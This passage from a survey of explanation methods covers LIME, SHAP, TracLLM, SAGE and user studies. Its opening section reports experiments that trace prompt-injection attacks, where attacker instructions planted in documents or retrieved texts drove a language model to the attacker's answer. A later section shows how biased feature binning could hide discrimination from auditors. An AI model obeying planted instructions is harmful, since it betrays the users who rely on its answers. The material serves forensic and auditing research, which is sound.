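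TracLLM also averages only the largest 20% or so of each group's marginal contributions, because a passage may matter only once another passage with part of the argument has been included. These scores are no longer Shapley values and needn't add up to the total. Wang and colleagues prove that, with exact Shapley values, the search finds the passages behind an answer when the answer requires all of them or when any one of them is enough, provided the user asks for at least that many.

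They tested methods on documents that contained an attacker's text and had produced the attacker's answer. MuSiQue consists of long documents with the malicious instruction inserted five times. For NQ, the context was 50 retrieved texts, with up to five false ones among them. Precision is the share of reported passages that came from the attacker:

| Method | MuSiQue precision | Seconds | NQ precision | Seconds |
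|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.06 | 8.8 | 0.11 | 1.7 |
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 0.22 | 2.2 | 0.74 | 0.9 |
| Removing one passage at a time | 0.17 | 192.1 | 0.24 | 32.5 |
| Shapley, permutation sampling | 0.68 | 455.9 | 0.82 | 152.2 |
| ContextCite, 500 copies | 0.72 | 410.7 | 0.83 | 179.5 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.87 | 1.8 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 | 0.89 | 144.2 |

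The method in the "each passage alone" row gives the model one passage at a time and measures the probability of the answer. It was almost as precise as TracLLM in about 1% of the time. It worked well on these attacks because each malicious passage could usually produce the answer by itself. Removing one passage at a time did so badly for the same reason, since the remaining malicious passages could still produce the answer. Testing passages alone would fail if the model had to combine "Alice is taller than Bob" with "Bob is taller than Charlie". But it is so fast that an investigator who suspects an attack could reasonably try it first.

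Shapley values can also help choose what goes into a prompt. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) uses them to rank retrieved passages and discard the least useful. It relies on permutation sampling, so shortening one prompt with 20 passages and 50 orderings would take about 1,000 passes through the model.

### Explaining a stand-in for the model

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids repeated passes by explaining a nearest-neighbour predictor instead of the language model. It stores an embedding of the text before each token in the context. For each token of the answer, the predictor finds the most similar stored text and predicts the token that followed it. Exact Shapley values for this predictor are quick to calculate.

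On Natural Questions, where people marked the passage that contains the answer, TokenShapley's top five sentences had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.417, compared with 0.405 for ContextCite with 64 copies and 0.412 with 256. On news summaries, deleting TokenShapley's top sentences reduced the answer's log-probability by 1.01 for Llama-3, while deleting those chosen by ContextCite with 64 copies reduced it by 1.38. So TokenShapley is better at finding text that matches an answer than at finding the text that influenced the model.

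This difference comes partly from the formula, which can give a context token a positive score only if it is identical to the answer token. The instruction "reply in French" would therefore get no positive score for the French words in an answer, even though it caused them.

A matching sentence can also receive credit when the model could have produced the answer without it. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) extends TokenShapley to distinguish this case from actual use of the source. With k sources, it counts a source as used if it has at least 1/k of the total positive score. But the shares add up to one, so whenever any source has a positive score, at least one must reach this threshold, even if the answer didn't depend on any of them.

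## What can a single explanation be relied on to show?

An accurate Shapley value is a feature's share of the difference between one prediction and the model's average output. Users usually want to know something else, such as whether a higher income would have got a loan approved, or whether a model ignores the watermark on an X-ray. Checking an explanation therefore involves three questions: whether the program computed the scores accurately, whether the scores answer the user's question, and whether they help the user make better decisions. A method that passes one of these checks can still fail another.

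### Checking the scores

Once the user has chosen a value function for Shapley values, or the settings for LIME, the quantities being estimated are fixed, and more model evaluations bring the scores closer to them.

It is harder to check whether the scores describe the model well. A common test removes the highest-scoring features and measures how much the output changes. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) points out that a bad result can occur either because the explanation chose the wrong features or because the model responded strangely to a damaged input. In one example, LIME correctly gives high scores to the patches of a photograph that show a bird's body. The network still predicts a kind of bird after those patches are removed, so LIME does badly on the test, though the cause may be how the network responds to the damaged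 photograph.

Akhavan Rahnama prefers tests on models that people can read, like LIME's test on ten-word classifiers, because they avoid this ambiguity.

### Three models with the same Shapley value

Suppose a lender's model computes a credit score from income alone, and the incomes in the background data are spread evenly from 0 to €100,000. An applicant earns €50,000. The table gives the outputs of three possible models, which change in straight lines between the incomes shown:

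| Income | €0 | €40,000 | €50,000 | €60,000 | €100,000 | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising near the applicant | 0 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 0 | +20 |
| Falling near the applicant | 0 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 0 | +20 |
| Flat near the applicant | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | +20 |

All three models give the applicant a score of 50 and have an average output of 30, so income's Shapley value is +20 in each. But a small pay rise would raise her credit score under the first model, lower it under the second and leave it unchanged under the third. A positive Shapley value therefore doesn't imply that raising the feature raises the output.

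If we change the outputs at €0 and €100,000 from 0 to 50, the average output of every model becomes 50, and all three Shapley values fall to zero. The outputs between €40,000 and €60,000 stay the same, so a small pay rise still changes the first two models' outputs. A Shapley value of zero therefore doesn't mean that the output is insensitive to the feature.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment.

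An accurate nonzero interventional SHAP value proves that the model uses the feature somewhere, because features the model ignores get a value of zero. The model may use it only for inputs unlike the one being explained, as in the flat model, where income matters only below €40,000 and above €60,000.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the problem is general. Their theorem covers every method that satisfies two conditions:

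- **Completeness:** the efficiency axiom, under which the scores add up to the prediction minus the average output.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

Interventional SHAP satisfies both, and so does integrated gradients for sufficiently smooth models.

To see why these conditions cause trouble, suppose a model uses only income. Linearity lets us treat income as the only feature, and completeness then forces income's score to equal the model's output for the applicant minus its average output. The model's behaviour near the applicant's income has little influence on that average, because outputs for distant incomes can raise or lower it by any amount. The proof constructs a model with any chosen behaviour near the applicant's income and any chosen score by attaching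 a straight line on one side, with a slope that produces the required average.

Bilodeau and colleagues express the consequence as a limit on what a user can learn. Suppose she wants to decide between two hypotheses, that the output rises with income near her own or that it falls. She sees only the scores, and may apply any decision rule to them, including one that involves tossing a coin. The rule's specificity is its probability of accepting "rises" when that is true, and its sensitivity is its probability of rejecting "rises" when "falls" is true. Both are worst-case figures, taken over all models that fit the hypothesis. The theorem is

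specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Ignoring the scores and tossing a coin achieves 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and always answering "falls" achieves 0 + 1 = 1. No rule based on the scores can guarantee a total above 1.

The proof uses one rising model and one falling model. Because their scores are identical, the rule rejects "rises" with the same probability p for both. Its specificity is therefore at most 1 − p and its sensitivity at most p.

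The theorem assumes that the background data include some values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, which is almost always true. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with straight lines elsewhere, as neural networks of moderate size can. The theorem applies to exact scores, so taking more samples doesn't help. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but don't prove one.

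The theorem doesn't apply to LIME, because LIME's coefficients don't have to add up to a particular total. It doesn't apply to the gradient either, which is the model's rate of change at the input and correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change. This doesn't show that either method is reliable for larger changes.

### How far does the theorem reach?

A user can learn much more from a score if she knows that the model is simple. Suppose a linear model of flat prices subtracts €10,000 for each kilometre from the city centre. A flat 2 kilometres nearer than average gets a score of +€20,000 for distance, even though price falls with distance. Knowing that the model is linear, she can divide +€20,000 by −2 kilometres and recover the coefficient exactly. The theorem doesn't apply here because linear models are not a rich enough class.

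The worst case may also be rare. Training doesn't select at random from the functions a network could compute, and the theorem doesn't establish how often a trained network behaves like the rising or falling model above. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this by calculating how often the sign of the score disagrees with the slope at x = 1 for the one-feature models axⁿ − x, where n is at least 2 and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the feature averages zero and xⁿ averages between 1/2 and 1, the signs disagree for at least a quarter of the models.

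The same calculation shows that the sign is wrong for fewer than half of them, so in this family it is more accurate than a coin toss. All the errors are negative scores for rising outputs, so a positive score is always right, but a user could rely on this only if she knew that the model came from this family.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, study how much a user has to know about a model in advance to learn from an explanation. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the explained prediction alone would allow. By this definition, interventional SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative when the depth has a known limit.

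Shapley values depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the input being explained. When features are continuous, a random sample of other inputs almost certainly contains no such match. A deep enough tree can then give each sampled input its own tiny leaf, with any output, and still produce the same Shapley values. A tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves, so it can't do this for a large sample.

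The negative result holds even for additive models built from unlimited trees. For these models, a Shapley value correctly measures a feature's contribution to the prediction being explained, but it doesn't restrict what that feature would contribute at any other value, however close.

This standard is strict because an explanation must make a pattern of predictions impossible, not just unlikely. Günther and colleagues say that explanations can still be useful for exploring data or finding bugs, where an occasional wrong inference does little harm. For high-stakes uses, they recommend that developers also tell users how complex the model is. Even then, an explanation counts as "informative" if it rules out anything at all, which is a low bar.

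Some researchers respond by changing the scores. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues that completeness is too restrictive and keeps only linearity, so the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not cover its method. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features can fail even for very simple functions when features are correlated, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. Neither proposal makes it safe to infer a model's behaviour near an input from an ordinary Shapley value.

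### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether the problem appears in practice. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image collections, and explained predictions for 20 test examples. To find the right answers, they made 20 copies of each example for each feature they tested, changing only that feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction.

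They asked two questions about a feature. For recourse, which means finding what someone could change to get a different prediction, they asked whether the output tends to be higher when the feature goes up or when it goes down. For spurious features, which a model ought to ignore, they asked whether the output varies unusually strongly when the feature changes. They answered each question by applying a simple rule to the scores, using their sign and size for recourse and only their size for spurious features.

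SHAP did about as well as random guessing on both questions in almost every experiment. LIME, gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did so on images.

These results are evidence that the theorem matters in practice for SHAP, but they are weaker evidence about LIME as people normally use it. The LIME in these tests fitted a linear formula to 100 slightly noisy copies of the input, without the bins that the software uses by default for tables. It therefore estimated something close to the slope needed to answer the recourse question. In the image tests, each feature was a single pixel, while LIME normally scores whole patches.

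### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users first define exactly what they want to know and then run the model on the inputs needed to answer it. In the tests on tables, answering the recourse question correctly this way took 20 model evaluations per feature, or about 200 for a table with ten columns. SHAP used 50,000 evaluations per explanation (500 coalitions times 100 background rows).

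For spurious features, they calculate how many evaluations this takes. Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature does, and we want to detect an output change of at least 0.01 as the feature increases by up to 0.05. An output that moves by 0.01 can't return immediately, so it differs from its original value over a stretch about 0.02 wide, which is 40% of the range. Each random evaluation has a 40% chance of revealing the change, so five have a 92% chance.

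Direct testing takes many more evaluations when several features might matter only in combination. In the worst case, the number grows exponentially with the number of features tested together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the chance of detection per evaluation falls to about 0.4¹⁰, or 1 in 9,500. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a 90% chance of detection takes roughly 20,000 evaluations, but the earlier KernelSHAP example took about ten times as many for each prediction. The guarantee also requires a known limit on how fast the output can change, which few users of a black box have.

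*A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability* (Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues, 2025) studies models that predict whether a drilling prospect contains oil or gas. It calls a feature necessary to the extent that changing it alone changes the prediction, and sufficient to the extent that giving its value to other prospects produces the same prediction for them. The features that LIME or SHAP ranked higher were not always more necessary or more sufficient. But this method changes each feature independently, so it can also run the model on prospects that could not exist.

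### How often do methods disagree?

A user who checks one explanation against another may find that they disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees worried mainly about differences in the top features, their order and the signs of their scores. All but one thought that the sizes of the scores couldn't be compared between methods.

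Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods. They ran the sampling methods until the results settled, or with far more samples than usual, so sampling noise can't account for much of the disagreement:

- **Tables:** for a neural network that used seven facts about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in largely opposite orders for some defendants.
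- **Text:** for a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position.
- **Images:** LIME and KernelSHAP shared 95% of their top patches, and 82% had the same position and sign in both lists.

LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on images, probably because they scored the same patches. Gradient-based methods, which score individual pixels, disagreed strongly with one another on the same task.

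The choice of value function also causes disagreement within SHAP. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value that differ only in what replaces a missing feature. The versions fell into families with similar rankings, and using a fixed baseline of zero gave different rankings from drawing replacements from the data.

Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong. In the fever and cough example, LIME's coefficients and the Shapley values had opposite signs because they measured different things. Two explanations can also agree without measuring what the user wants to know. For example, SHAP and integrated gradients, averaged over the same background data, both give income +20 in all three credit models above.

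Practitioners have no established way to settle these conflicts. When Krishna and colleagues showed them pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do. They chose KernelSHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it.

Explanations can also change when a developer retrains a model, even if its accuracy stays the same. If two columns are nearly identical, the model may rely on the first after one training run and on the second after the next. A ranking that is faithful to each model then has to change between runs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete (putting every pair of features in order) all at once. Its remedy is to average the scores over many trained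 models. The average is stable, but it no longer ranks the features within a correlated group, and it describes the set of models instead of the one in use.

### Changing how a feature is recorded

A SHAP ranking can change when a feature is represented differently, even if the model and the method stay the same. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) trained a model on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. SHAP ranked age as the most important feature in the prediction for one person. They then divided ages into 12 equal ranges and replaced each age with the median age in its range. When they explained the same model's prediction again, age fell to fifth.

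The second explanation describes a different function, one that rounds the age before passing it to the model. A reader cannot tell this from the finished chart alone. LIME is vulnerable too, because its coefficients depend on the number of bins.

In a separate experiment, Hwang and colleagues retrained the model each time they changed the ranges. Age's rank then moved by as many as 20 places for some people, but part of that movement may reflect real differences between the models.

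A company could use this sensitivity to hide discrimination. Hwang and colleagues searched for age ranges that pushed age as far down the ranking as possible without retraining the model. They required the explanations to match the model's original decisions at least as often as explanations based on equal ranges, which matched at least 88% of the time. In a second task, predicting who has public health insurance, merging Black and White people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero. Hwang and colleagues advise auditors to examine both the model and how the company prepared its data.

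### Do explanations help people?

The best-known evidence that LIME helps people comes from an experiment with a deliberately bad classifier. LIME's developers trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The developers then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight of the predictions were correct, and the other two were wrong, one for a husky in snow and one for a wolf without snow.

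At first, 10 of the 27 students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, only 3 trusted the model and 25 mentioned snow.

The change is large, but no control group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, and some students might have noticed the snow anyway. The flaw was also unusually easy to see, because the classifier relied on one familiar thing in the background. The experiment is good evidence that LIME can suggest what a model might be relying on. A developer can then test the suggestion, for example by replacing the snow behind a husky with grass.

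Recent controlled studies have tested whether explanations improve decisions, with less encouraging results. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. Participants judged whether cases were risky using a model's score and either one of the eight versions of the Shapley value or no explanation. The researchers randomised the conditions and kept the display the same, so only the explanation scores differed.

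No version of the explanations made participants' decisions more accurate, but having explanations consistently made people more confident. With 37 participants, the study could have missed a small benefit. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is still worrying because it can lead people to accept a model's mistakes. Standard measures of an explanation's quality, such as how few features it relies on and how much the output changes when those features are removed, did not predict which explanations people found clear or useful.

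People may not read explanations closely either. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analyses an online study in which 283 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants made a prediction, saw an AI system's suggestion and then made a final choice. About three quarters of the participants also saw which facts had influenced the suggestion, shown as highlighting, a bar chart or text.

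In the second round of the study, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside one explanation. Of the participants who saw that explanation, 87% missed the instruction. This figure probably overstates how often people ignore explanations that matter to them. The instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, and participants generally spent about half as long on suggestions they already agreed with. The researchers also concluded that they had hidden the instruction too well.

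Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's suggestions, close to the AI's 73%. These figures include the 72 people who saw no explanation, so the rise is evidence that the suggestions helped, but it can't be attributed to the explanations.

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey of user studies that found explanations had inconsistent effects on trust, understanding and performance. Differences between tasks may account for some of this. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two controlled studies, one on detecting deceptive text and one on judging whether a text is positive or negative. In the deception task, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. The two tasks differed substantially in how much explanations could add to people's unaided performance.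 The paper therefore suggests testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply the information they lack.

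## How are single explanations combined into a statement about a class or dataset?

The most common way to combine local explanations is to average the absolute values of each feature's scores over many predictions. The result ranks features by how much they typically move the model's output, but it doesn't show the direction. Other methods average the scores within one class, or choose a few explanations to represent the rest. SAGE, a global method based on Shapley values, measures how much each feature improves the model's accuracy, so its results can be very different.

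### Mean absolute SHAP

The mean absolute SHAP value of feature j over n instances is

Iⱼ = (1/n) · Σ |φⱼ(xᵢ)|

where φⱼ(xᵢ) is the feature's SHAP value for instance xᵢ. Ignoring the sign stops opposite effects from cancelling, as those of being male and being female would in the *Titanic* model. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2022), in *Summarize with Caution*, point out that many common tools produce global scores this way, although local methods weren't designed to describe a model's overall behaviour.

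The average doesn't distinguish a large effect on a few patients from a small effect on all of them. A feature with a SHAP value of 0.5 for 2% of patients and zero for the rest averages 0.01, the same as a feature that moves every prediction by 0.01.

*Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Mehradfar, Sepehri and colleagues, 2026) used these averages to study the fatty particles that carry RNA medicines into the body. Most of them end up in the liver, which limits their use against diseases elsewhere. The researchers collected 476 formulations from 81 studies and trained three models to predict, from 808 features, whether a formulation acts mainly in the liver. They ranked the features for each model by mean absolute SHAP over the test set, then took each feature's median rank across the models.

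When they retrained the models on only the top 20 features, the random forest's AUC on the test set stayed at 0.866. (AUC is the probability that a model correctly orders a random pair with one formulation from each class.) The AUC fell from 0.874 to 0.851 for XGBoost, and from 0.839 to 0.724 for logistic regression. So the tree models predicted about as well with 20 features as with all 808. But this doesn't show that the original models ignored the other 788 features, because a retrained model can often get the same information from a correlated feature. The test set also had fewer than 100 formulations, too few to measure small differences in AUC reliably.

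Mehradfar and colleagues had to return to plots of the individual SHAP values to find the direction of each effect. In all three models, a higher proportion of ionizable lipid, one of the main ingredients, pushed predictions away from the liver. This pattern fits a separate laboratory study that wasn't in their data, in which the liver's share of protein production fell from 60.8% to 47.9% when the ionizable lipid was raised from 36.3% to 54.5% of the mixture. However, the proportions of the other ingredients also changed, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the ionizable lipid.

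### Why signed averages cancel

Marzouk and colleagues define a feature's global SHAP value as the signed average of its local values over the data distribution. This average does not reliably show the direction of a feature's effect if the dataset being averaged over is also the background data. For each instance, the SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the average output. Averaged over the whole dataset, this difference is zero, so the features' signed averages must sum to zero for any model.

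Every feature's SHAP values average to zero over the dataset. For interventional SHAP, the average of v(S) over all instances is the model's average output when the features in S come from one random row and the remaining features come from another. Both rows come from the same dataset, so swapping them doesn't change the average, and each coalition has the same average value as its complement. The averaged value function therefore has no odd part, and its Shapley values are all zero, as the discussion of paired sampling showed. For conditional SHAP, v(S) averages to the model's overall average output for every S, so adding a feature never changes that average.

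In practice, programs use a sample of background rows, so the averages come out close to zero instead of exactly zero, and the remainder is sampling error. (The argument assumes that every explanation is about the same output. It doesn't apply if each one is about the probability of that instance's own correct class.)

Signed averages can be informative when the background data differs from the instances being explained. If a bank explains its predictions for women using men as the background, the averages add up to the difference between the two groups' mean predictions. Averages within a class likewise add up to the mean output for that class minus the mean output for the background data.

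### Two models with the same averages

A class average can still be misleading about what a feature does. Suppose a model computes f = x₁ · x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and each is equally likely to be 1 or −1. As in the earlier example of a model that multiplies its features, the two share the output equally, so each SHAP value is x₁ · x₂/2:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output | SHAP value of x₁ | SHAP value of x₂ |
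|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | +1/2 | +1/2 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | +1/2 | +1/2 |

Over the whole dataset, each feature has a signed average of 0 and a mean absolute value of 1/2. In the positive class (the first and last rows), both signed averages are +1/2. However, x₁ is −1 in half of that class, and an input with x₁ = 1 is no more likely to be positive than one with x₁ = −1, so the average does not show that a high x₁ favours the positive class. The average of +1/2 is correct as a division of credit, because x₁ helped to raise the output in both rows, but only in combination with x₂.

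A model that computes (x₁ + x₂)/2 has SHAP values x₁/2 and x₂/2, so the mean absolute values are again 1/2. Its output is positive only for the input (1, 1), where both SHAP values are +1/2. All these averages match those of the first model, but x₁ = 1 favours the positive class only in this model. A plot of x₁'s SHAP values against x₁ would distinguish the two models, because at x₁ = 1 the additive model always gives +1/2, while the first model gives +1/2 and −1/2 equally often.

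### Averaging LIME's scores for words

Every row of a table has a value in each column, but most words are missing from most documents. Any average over documents therefore has to treat rare and common words in some way. Ribeiro and colleagues give each word the global score

Iⱼ = √(Σ |wᵢⱼ|)

where wᵢⱼ is the word's LIME coefficient in document i. The square root narrows the gaps between words but doesn't change their order, so the ranking depends on the sum. An alternative is to divide the sum by the number of documents in which the word has a coefficient. The two rules can rank the same words in opposite orders, as in this invented example:

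| Word | Documents | Size of coefficient | LIME's global score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 900 | 0.01 | 3.0 | 0.01 |
| excellent | 20 | 0.30 | 2.4 | 0.30 |
| Zanzibar | 1 | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.40 |

LIME's global score is high for "the" because its many tiny coefficients add up, while the average is high for a word that appeared only once. *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* (van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas, 2019) proposes both the average and another alternative, homogeneity-weighted importance. The latter multiplies LIME's global score by a factor that ranges from 0 for the words whose importance is spread most evenly over the classes to 1 for those most concentrated in one class. This lowers the score of "the", but it would also lower the score of a word that strongly affected many classes.

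Three rules for ranking words across a dataset (LIME's global score, the average and homogeneity weighting) were tested on two text classifiers. One classified sentences as positive or negative, and the other sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics. The test removed words from each text in order of global rank and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. Removing words by LIME's global score lowered the probability only slightly more than removing words at random, and the first few words removed had no more effect than random ones. The other two rules did much better. The average was slightly ahead on the two-class task, and homogeneity weighting was ahead on the 20 topics.

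*Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It used Anchors, another local method, which marks a word as an anchor if the prediction usually stays the same when other words in the document are randomly replaced. In its tests, the average did worst, and the square-root score did about as well as the best rule.

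The two studies used different tests, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Van der Linden and colleagues removed the same number of words from every document, while Mor and colleagues removed only the 20 highest-ranked words for a class, wherever they occurred. The average ranks rare words highest, so removing its top 20 leaves most documents unchanged. For reviews of home and kitchen products, its top words included "castle", "boys" and "wars". The choice of rule should therefore depend on whether the user wants words that affect many predictions or words that have a large effect when they occur.

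Mor and colleagues propose a compromise in which, with their settings, a word's score is twice its share of all anchors minus its share of all the words that weren't anchors. A common word that is only occasionally an anchor scores low, and so does a rare word, because it makes up a tiny share of the anchors. For the same reviews, the top words became "great", "love", "best" and "excellent".

### Scores for one class

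NormLIME, from Ahern, Noack and colleagues (2020), in *NormLime*, calculates a separate set of scores for each class. It takes the LIME explanations of all inputs that the model assigned to that class, and for each feature averages

|w| × (|w| / total size of the coefficients in that explanation)

over the explanations that use the feature. The second factor gives more weight to features that dominate their explanation. A coefficient of 0.4 contributes 0.32 if the coefficients in its explanation total 0.5, but only 0.08 if they total 2. Because the average leaves out explanations that don't use the feature, NormLIME can overrate a rare feature, just as the simple average does.

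Ahern and colleagues tested NormLIME on a network that recognises handwritten digits. For each digit, they showed people four images, each made by a different method, and asked which best highlighted the pixels that distinguish that digit from the others. In 83 completed surveys, NormLIME received 939 votes, LIME 438, and two gradient-based methods 151 and 132.

The preference is clear, but the question was about digits, not the network, so people could prefer an image that looks like a convincing 9 even if the network relied on something else. The version of LIME in the comparison also combined coefficients by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which isn't the formula that Ribeiro and colleagues use.

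Digits suit this kind of averaging because they are all centred and about the same size, so a pixel plays a similar role in each image. In ordinary photographs, the top left patch may show sky in one and a bird in another. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore say that a global score for images needs features that are comparable across images, such as the colours within a patch, and leave this to future work.

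### Choosing a few explanations to read

A program can keep individual explanations intact, instead of averaging them, by choosing a few that together cover the model's behaviour. SP-LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced along with LIME, chooses as many explanations as the user is willing to read. It tries to maximise coverage, which is the total global score of the features that appear in at least one chosen explanation.

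SP-LIME builds the set greedily, each time adding the explanation that increases coverage the most. Suppose the global scores are 4 for "God", 3 for "church", 2 for "Posting" and 1 for "Host", and there are three explanations:

| Explanation | Coverage alone | Added after choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| A: God, church | 7 | – |
| B: God, Posting | 6 | 2 |
| C: Posting, Host | 3 | 3 |

SP-LIME chooses A first and then C, because B mostly repeats what A covers. This greedy method always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. It also reduces the harm from the bias of LIME's global score towards common words, since a word like "the" adds nothing once a chosen explanation contains it.

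Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether such a selection helps people choose between models. They compared the classifier of posts about Christianity and atheism that relied on words like "Posting" with a version they trained after removing many such words from the data. The original classifier scored 94.0% on ordinary test posts, and the cleaned one scored 88.6%. On 1,638 web pages about the same subjects, the original scored 57.3% and the cleaned one 69.0%, so someone who chose by accuracy on the test posts would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

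The participants were recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk and had a basic knowledge of religion but no expertise in machine learning. Each saw explanations from both classifiers side by side for six documents, with up to six highlighted words per explanation, and then chose the classifier they expected to work better in the real world. The four conditions, with 100 people each, combined two explanation methods (LIME or greedy removal of words) with two ways of choosing documents (at random or by coverage). People were good at identifying the better classifier in every condition, and did best with LIME explanations of documents chosen by coverage.

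In a second experiment, participants read explanations of the worse classifier and marked words that it shouldn't use. The researchers retrained it without those words and repeated the process twice. Accuracy on the web pages improved considerably after about 11 minutes of work per classifier, and it improved more with SP-LIME than with randomly chosen explanations.

These experiments are good evidence that a small, varied set of explanations can reveal a flaw that test accuracy does not show. But the flaw was easy to recognise, and the first experiment had no group that saw the documents without explanations.

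*ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) uses a different standard for a representative explanation, treating each local explanation as a small model that can also predict the outputs for other instances. It looks for a few such models so that, for almost every instance, at least one closely matches the original model's output. Users can choose to maximise the share of instances with an acceptable error, minimise the average error, or balance the two.

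On 12 datasets, about five explanations often matched the original model as closely as a full set of 500. In one test, a random forest distinguished quarks from gluons in simulated particle collisions. Four linear models were enough to summarise the forest, and their coefficients agreed with physical theory.

The result is a set of rules that each apply to some instances, so the user also needs to know which rule applies to a new instance. Seppäläinen and colleagues use the rule assigned to the most similar training instance, but this doesn't always work well. On census data about income, a single linear model imitated the classifier on new people better than even the full set of local explanations did.

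*Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction* (Li, Cummings and Mintz, 2020) leaves some instances unexplained to make the explanations of the rest more accurate. On medical tasks with several classes, the explanations it selected agreed with the model on about 90% of the cases they covered, but covered only 40% to 50% of the data. Global surrogates covered all the data but agreed with the model only 70% of the time. *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (2020) builds a tree with individual explanations at the bottom, one explanation per cluster of similar instances in the middle, and one for the whole dataset at the top, so users can choose the level of detail.

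### SAGE measures predictive performance

All these methods describe how features affect the model's output, whether or not the output is correct. SAGE (Shapley Additive Global importancE), from Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, describes how features affect its accuracy. Its value function for a coalition S is

v(S) = average loss with no features known − average loss with the features in S known

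where the loss measures the error of a prediction, for example its squared difference from the correct answer. The Shapley values of v divide the model's total improvement over a constant prediction among the features.

The model x₁ · x₂ illustrates how SAGE differs from mean absolute SHAP. If the correct answer is always x₁ · x₂, predicting the average of 0 has a squared error of 1. Knowing one feature doesn't reduce this error, but knowing both reduces it to 0. The features share the reduction of 1 equally, so each gets a SAGE value of +1/2.

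Now suppose the correct answers are random and unrelated to the features. The model still outputs 1 or −1, so its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, which averages to 2. That is worse than the error of 1 from always predicting 0, so each feature gets a SAGE value of −1/2. The mean absolute SHAP values are 1/2 in both cases because they don't depend on the correct answers.

This makes SAGE useful for finding features that harm a model. Covert and colleagues changed the encoding of a single column in a bank's test data, for example by shifting the month by one. The model's accuracy fell, and they could trace the fall to the month because its SAGE value had clearly dropped.

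Covert and colleagues define SAGE with conditional averages. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) points out that this definition can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. The SAGE program instead uses interventional averages, which avoid this problem.

Sarpong and Commey warn against using any global Shapley score to select features without checking that it suits the purpose, citing counterexamples which show that the Shapley axioms don't guarantee a good selection. A simpler measure may do as well. In one test, Covert and colleagues retrained models on thousands of subsets of features and correlated the models' performance with the total importance of their features. They scored importance with SAGE and with permutation tests, which shuffle one column at a time and measure how much accuracy falls. The correlations for the two methods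 differed by less than 0.01 on all five datasets. The comparison didn't include mean absolute SHAP. A permutation test on 20 features needs only about 21 evaluations per row, though it can misjudge features that matter mainly in combination.

### What it costs to explain a whole dataset

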